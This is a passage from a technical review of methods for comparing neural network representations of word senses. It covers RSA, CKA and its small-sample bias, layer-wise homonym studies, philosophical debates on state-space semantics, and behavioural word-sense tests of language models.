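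Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, developed a related correction for image models. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in early layers, even in a network with random weights. Cui and colleagues therefore fit the table of input similarities to each network's table by regression and subtract it:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

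Here $K$ is the network's table, $K_0$ is the input table, and $\hat\alpha$ is the coefficient that minimizes the remainder. Before the correction, the first layers of two networks scrambled with random noise had a similarity of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a network trained on similar images. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

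For words, a table that records only whether two senses share a word is a safer choice of $K_0$ than the distances between token embeddings. Embeddings already contain some meaning, so subtracting those distances would remove some of that meaning along with the word form.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular alternative to RSA for comparing layers or whole models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row per sense and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for another layer or model. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

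$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the sum, over all pairs of senses, of the pair's similarity in $X$ times its similarity in $Y$. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities and is closely related to RSA.

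Doubling all the activations in $X$ or rotating the activation space leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties because two models trained from different random starts may learn much the same thing with their neurons in a different order. CKA let them match corresponding layers in such models, which older indices failed to do. Some of those indices are also unchanged by any stretching of the space. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such an index is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, because it gives every full-rank set of activations the same score. Studies of word senses nearly always have more neurons than senses.

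Ignoring rotation makes CKA unsuitable for counting shared neurons. Here are two layers with two neurons each:

| Sense | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Money bank | (10, 0) | (6, 8) |
| River bank | (0, 10) | (−8, 6) |
| Animal bat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Layer B is a rotated copy of layer A, so all the distances are the same and CKA is 1. But with a threshold of 1 on the absolute activation, the two senses of "bank" share no active neurons in layer A and share both neurons in layer B. RSA with ordinary distances or cosines can't distinguish these layers either. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure for cases where individual neurons matter. It matches the neurons of two networks by what they respond to, regardless of their order, and allows networks of different sizes. Matching is unnecessary within a single model, because the same neurons process both sentences.

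### Few senses, many neurons

CKA can also be close to 1 for pure noise. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated tables of random numbers. If both have $P$ neurons and $N$ examples, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

For two layers as wide as GPT-2's, with 3,072 neurons each, this gives:

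| Number of senses | CKA between unrelated random activations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 0.987 |
| 814 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 |

Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so each sense is similar only to itself. CKA counts this pattern as agreement because it appears in both tables. Real activations vary along fewer independent directions than random numbers do, so the bias will usually be smaller than in the table, but a CKA of 0.9 over 40 senses is not evidence of anything without a control.

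Debiased CKA corrects for these self-comparisons and is close to 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared image models with recordings of people's brain activity. For MEG recordings, ordinary CKA was equally high whether or not they had shuffled the images, while debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a language model's representations raised ordinary CKA. RSA as described above avoids this bias because it leaves out the diagonal.

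### Homonyms layer by layer

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how 21 models represent homonyms at every layer. They had language models write ten sentences for each of a word's two senses, and experts checked the sentences. At each layer, they computed the angle between the word's vectors in each pair of sentences. Their disambiguation score is how many degrees closer same-sense pairs are than cross-sense pairs.

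They also subtracted a baseline from each kind of pair, using other words picked at random from the same sentences. This is a sensible way to control for topic, because if all the sentences about lending resemble one another, their other words will too, and the subtraction removes at least part of that resemblance.

| Model | Best English score | Layer | Best Chinese score | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
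| DeBERTa-v3-large | 25.3 | 12 of 24 | 6.8 | 15 of 24 |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | 18.0 | 6 of 12 | 10.6 | 11 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 6 of 32 | 6.7 | 24 of 32 |
| GPT-2 XL | 15.8 | 48 of 48 | 2.5 | 29 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0 | 8 of 28 | 6.9 | 10 of 28 |
| GPT-2 | 9.6 | 9 of 12 | 1.9 | 6 of 12 |

No single depth was best. The early peak in Llama is consistent with a Llama-2 study, cited in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. Measuring only the last layer could miss most of the separation between senses, especially since that separation can shrink late in the network.

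Ma and colleagues conclude that bidirectional models represent homonyms better than much larger left-to-right models. The results for DeBERTa and the English BERT models support this, but RoBERTa-large, which is also bidirectional, scored only 13.0 in English, below all three Llama models. Left-to-right models are also at a disadvantage whenever the helpful context follows the word, and Ma and colleagues do not mention controlling for this. The scores are also hard to compare between models, because a model whose vectors all point in roughly the same direction will have small angles between them, and therefore a low score, even if it separates the senses cleanly.

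Homonyms whose senses belong to different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action, scored higher than those with two nouns or two verbs. The paper's conclusion states the reverse at one point, but its results are clear. Ma and colleagues contrast this with findings that the human brain works harder on words like "fly". The two results don't conflict, since effort and distance differ, and a brain might work harder because the two readings are so far apart. The vectors may also differ simply because one marks a noun and the other a verb. Ma and colleagues collected no human data, so their study can't show which layers best match people.

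Other work does compare models with human ratings. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, cites a 2020 study by Nair and colleagues, who averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and found that the distances between these averages correlated with people's judgements of how related the senses were. Ma and colleagues mention a 2021 result in which models' vectors separated ambiguous uses much less sharply than people did. All these studies used whole word vectors, so the comparison with human ratings still has to be done for MLP neurons.

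### Whether dictionary senses are the right units

Using one table row per sense means assuming that each word has a definite number of senses, but people's judgements are more gradual. The RAW-C raters, for example, placed polysemous uses between homonyms and identical senses. Labelling such pairs only "same" or "different" loses this information.

Experts can reasonably disagree with some of a dictionary's labels. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, asked an expert in word meaning to choose the right WordNet definition for words in 400 contexts. The expert's choice differed from the official answer in 35 of them. A second expert judged 33 of these, about 8% of the total, to be borderline cases caused by WordNet's very fine distinctions, such as that between a country as a political body and a country as the people who live in it.

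Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025) conclude in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* that automatically grouping a word's uses by similarity does not yet work well. According to Marques and colleagues, no fully unsupervised method in that study did better than putting all the uses of a word into a single group. That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because many words have one dominant sense, but the result still means that automatic grouping can't simply replace the dictionary. RSA with graded ratings is a better way to avoid dictionaries, since it needs only the degree to which two uses are related.

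### Similar activation and shared content

A stronger claim is that two systems mean the same thing by a word if the word has the same neighbours in both. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a similar view, in which a concept is a position in a space with one dimension per neuron, and two people have similar concepts if the positions are similar.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions are comparable only within the same space. Two brains have different neurons, so the theory has to explain what makes a dimension in one the same as a dimension in the other. If they are the same because both stand for the same property, such as being edible, then the theory assumes sameness of meaning for the dimensions in order to explain similarity of meaning for everything else.

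They also asked which differences should count. Suppose one person thinks banks are dishonest and another trusts them. If every belief shifts the position of "bank", hardly any two people share the concept. If only some beliefs do, the theory needs a principled way to separate a word's meaning from people's beliefs about what it refers to.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell addressed the problem of dimensions with an experiment. They trained small networks to sort colours, using different input codes and numbers of hidden neurons. They measured the distances between each network's responses to all the colours, then correlated those distances across networks. The correlations were high even though the networks had no dimensions in common. Churchland took this up in a 1998 reply, arguing that two people share the pattern of distances among their concepts, so nobody has to match the axes. The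 procedure is essentially RSA, and Kornblith and colleagues list Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 paper among the work they built on.

This reply lets researchers compare different brains or networks, but it doesn't explain what gives the points their content. To correlate two tables, they have to know which point in one goes with which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they had shown every network the same colours. The distances alone don't show which points match. Suppose that in the "bank" and "bat" example, the two senses of each word are 0.2 apart and all other distances are 0.6. Swapping "bank" and "bat" throughout would then leave every distance unchanged. Something outside the table, such as the sentences that produce an activation or the effects it has, must determine which point is about banks. The problem of beliefs also remains.

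The objection about dimensions does not apply within a single model, because the same neurons are active in both sentences. However, the count of shared neurons has a similar limitation. It shows that two uses of "bank" have something in common inside the model, but not what they have in common.

Different activations need not reflect different meanings either. Grindrod points out that a model's vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence "London is the capital of England" comes first, although "Birds fly" means the same as before. Marques and colleagues' toolkit is open to this problem. It collects a word such as "current" from Wikipedia articles on physics, economics and geography, and measures how well its vectors separate by subject with the silhouette coefficient:

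$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is an occurrence's average distance to other occurrences from the same subject, and $b$ is its average distance to occurrences from the other subject. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.4, then $s$ is 0.25. The word's input vector is the same everywhere, so Marques and colleagues rightly attribute any separation in later layers to context. But context includes topic and style as well as sense. Running the same test on a word that keeps its meaning across subjects, such as "century", would show how much separation topic produces by itself.

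RSA and the silhouette coefficient have the same limitation as probes, because a layer could arrange the senses exactly as people do without later layers using that arrangement.

### Grindrod on transformers and polysemy

Grindrod asks what theory of word meaning a transformer would embody if we assume that it interprets sentences successfully. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several accounts of polysemy. One lists a word's senses. The core representation account gives the word a single stored meaning, which the context modifies. The meaning continuity account treats meanings as points in a continuous space, where a polysemous word covers a region.

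Transformers look like a clear case of meaning continuity, since they represent every use of a word as a vector. Grindrod argues that they also have a core representation, the token embedding that a word starts with in every sentence, which attention then modifies according to the context. On this view, transformers combine two accounts that philosophers had treated as rivals.

One objection is that an embedding may be too incomplete to count as a meaning. Grindrod replies that embeddings have sensible neighbours. In BERT, for example, the neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike".

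Homonyms are an awkward case because a transformer gives a word like "rock" a single embedding, just as it does a word with related senses. The nearest neighbours of "rock" in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk", but no single meaning lies halfway between geology and music. Grindrod accepts that this is counterintuitive but leaves open whether the embedding somehow marks the word as having separate meanings. Researchers have trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous words from older, fixed word vectors, but Grindrod knows of no such test on transformer embeddings.

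If two unrelated senses of "rock" share neurons in early layers because they start from this common embedding, the overlap does not show that they share a meaning, because the embedding is a mixture of the senses rather than a meaning they have in common. Grindrod discusses only attention and deliberately sets the MLP layers aside, so the argument does not directly imply how much neuron overlap should remain in later layers.

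### Behavioural tests

One can also ask a model what a word means, without looking inside it. In Meconi and colleagues' 400 contexts, GPT-4o chose the right WordNet definition 82.5% of the time, compared with 91.25% for the expert. Meconi and colleagues note that GPT-4o would have reached 88.75% without its serious errors, but it made 25 of these and the expert made only two. In one of its errors, GPT-4o took "started to cross the street" to involve jumping in surprise.

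The models did much better when they could explain a word freely. Annotators rated as good 96% of GPT-4o's explanations on the main test set and 98% of Llama-3.3-70B's on sentences from recent news. Part of the improvement comes from dropping WordNet's fine distinctions. The task is also easier, because an explanation can be good without ruling out every neighbouring sense.

Language models still struggled with rare and difficult senses. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) highlights GPT-4o's score of 45.6 on a set of cases that earlier specialised systems had all got wrong. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o's release in 2024, so these scores are little evidence of the current limits of AI. They matter here because the studies of model internals used models that are no newer than GPT-4o, and often far weaker.

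Navigli also describes a test that resembles separating a word's form from its meaning. Researchers replaced the ambiguous word with a made-up one but kept the original word's senses as the possible answers. GPT-4's accuracy was about 56%, compared with about 70% in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Without the original word, the model has to rely on context alone and can't use information about which sense is most common, so the drop doesn't show that it neglects context when the word is present.

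Behavioural and internal results sometimes don't match, as happened with the chat models that Capone and colleagues tested. A model can answer incorrectly even when its activations are well separated, and we can't tell from a correct answer which neurons produced it.

To connect the two, researchers would need to take both measurements on the same sentences in the same open-weight model. Llama-3.3-70B would be suitable, since Meconi and colleagues have already tested it. For each sentence, researchers could record whether the model picks the right sense and whether its activations at the word are closer to the average for the right sense or the wrong one. If the model makes more mistakes when its activations are closer to the wrong sense, even when both senses are equally common, the distances predict something about how it interprets words. Swapping activations between sentences would then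 test whether they also cause the errors.
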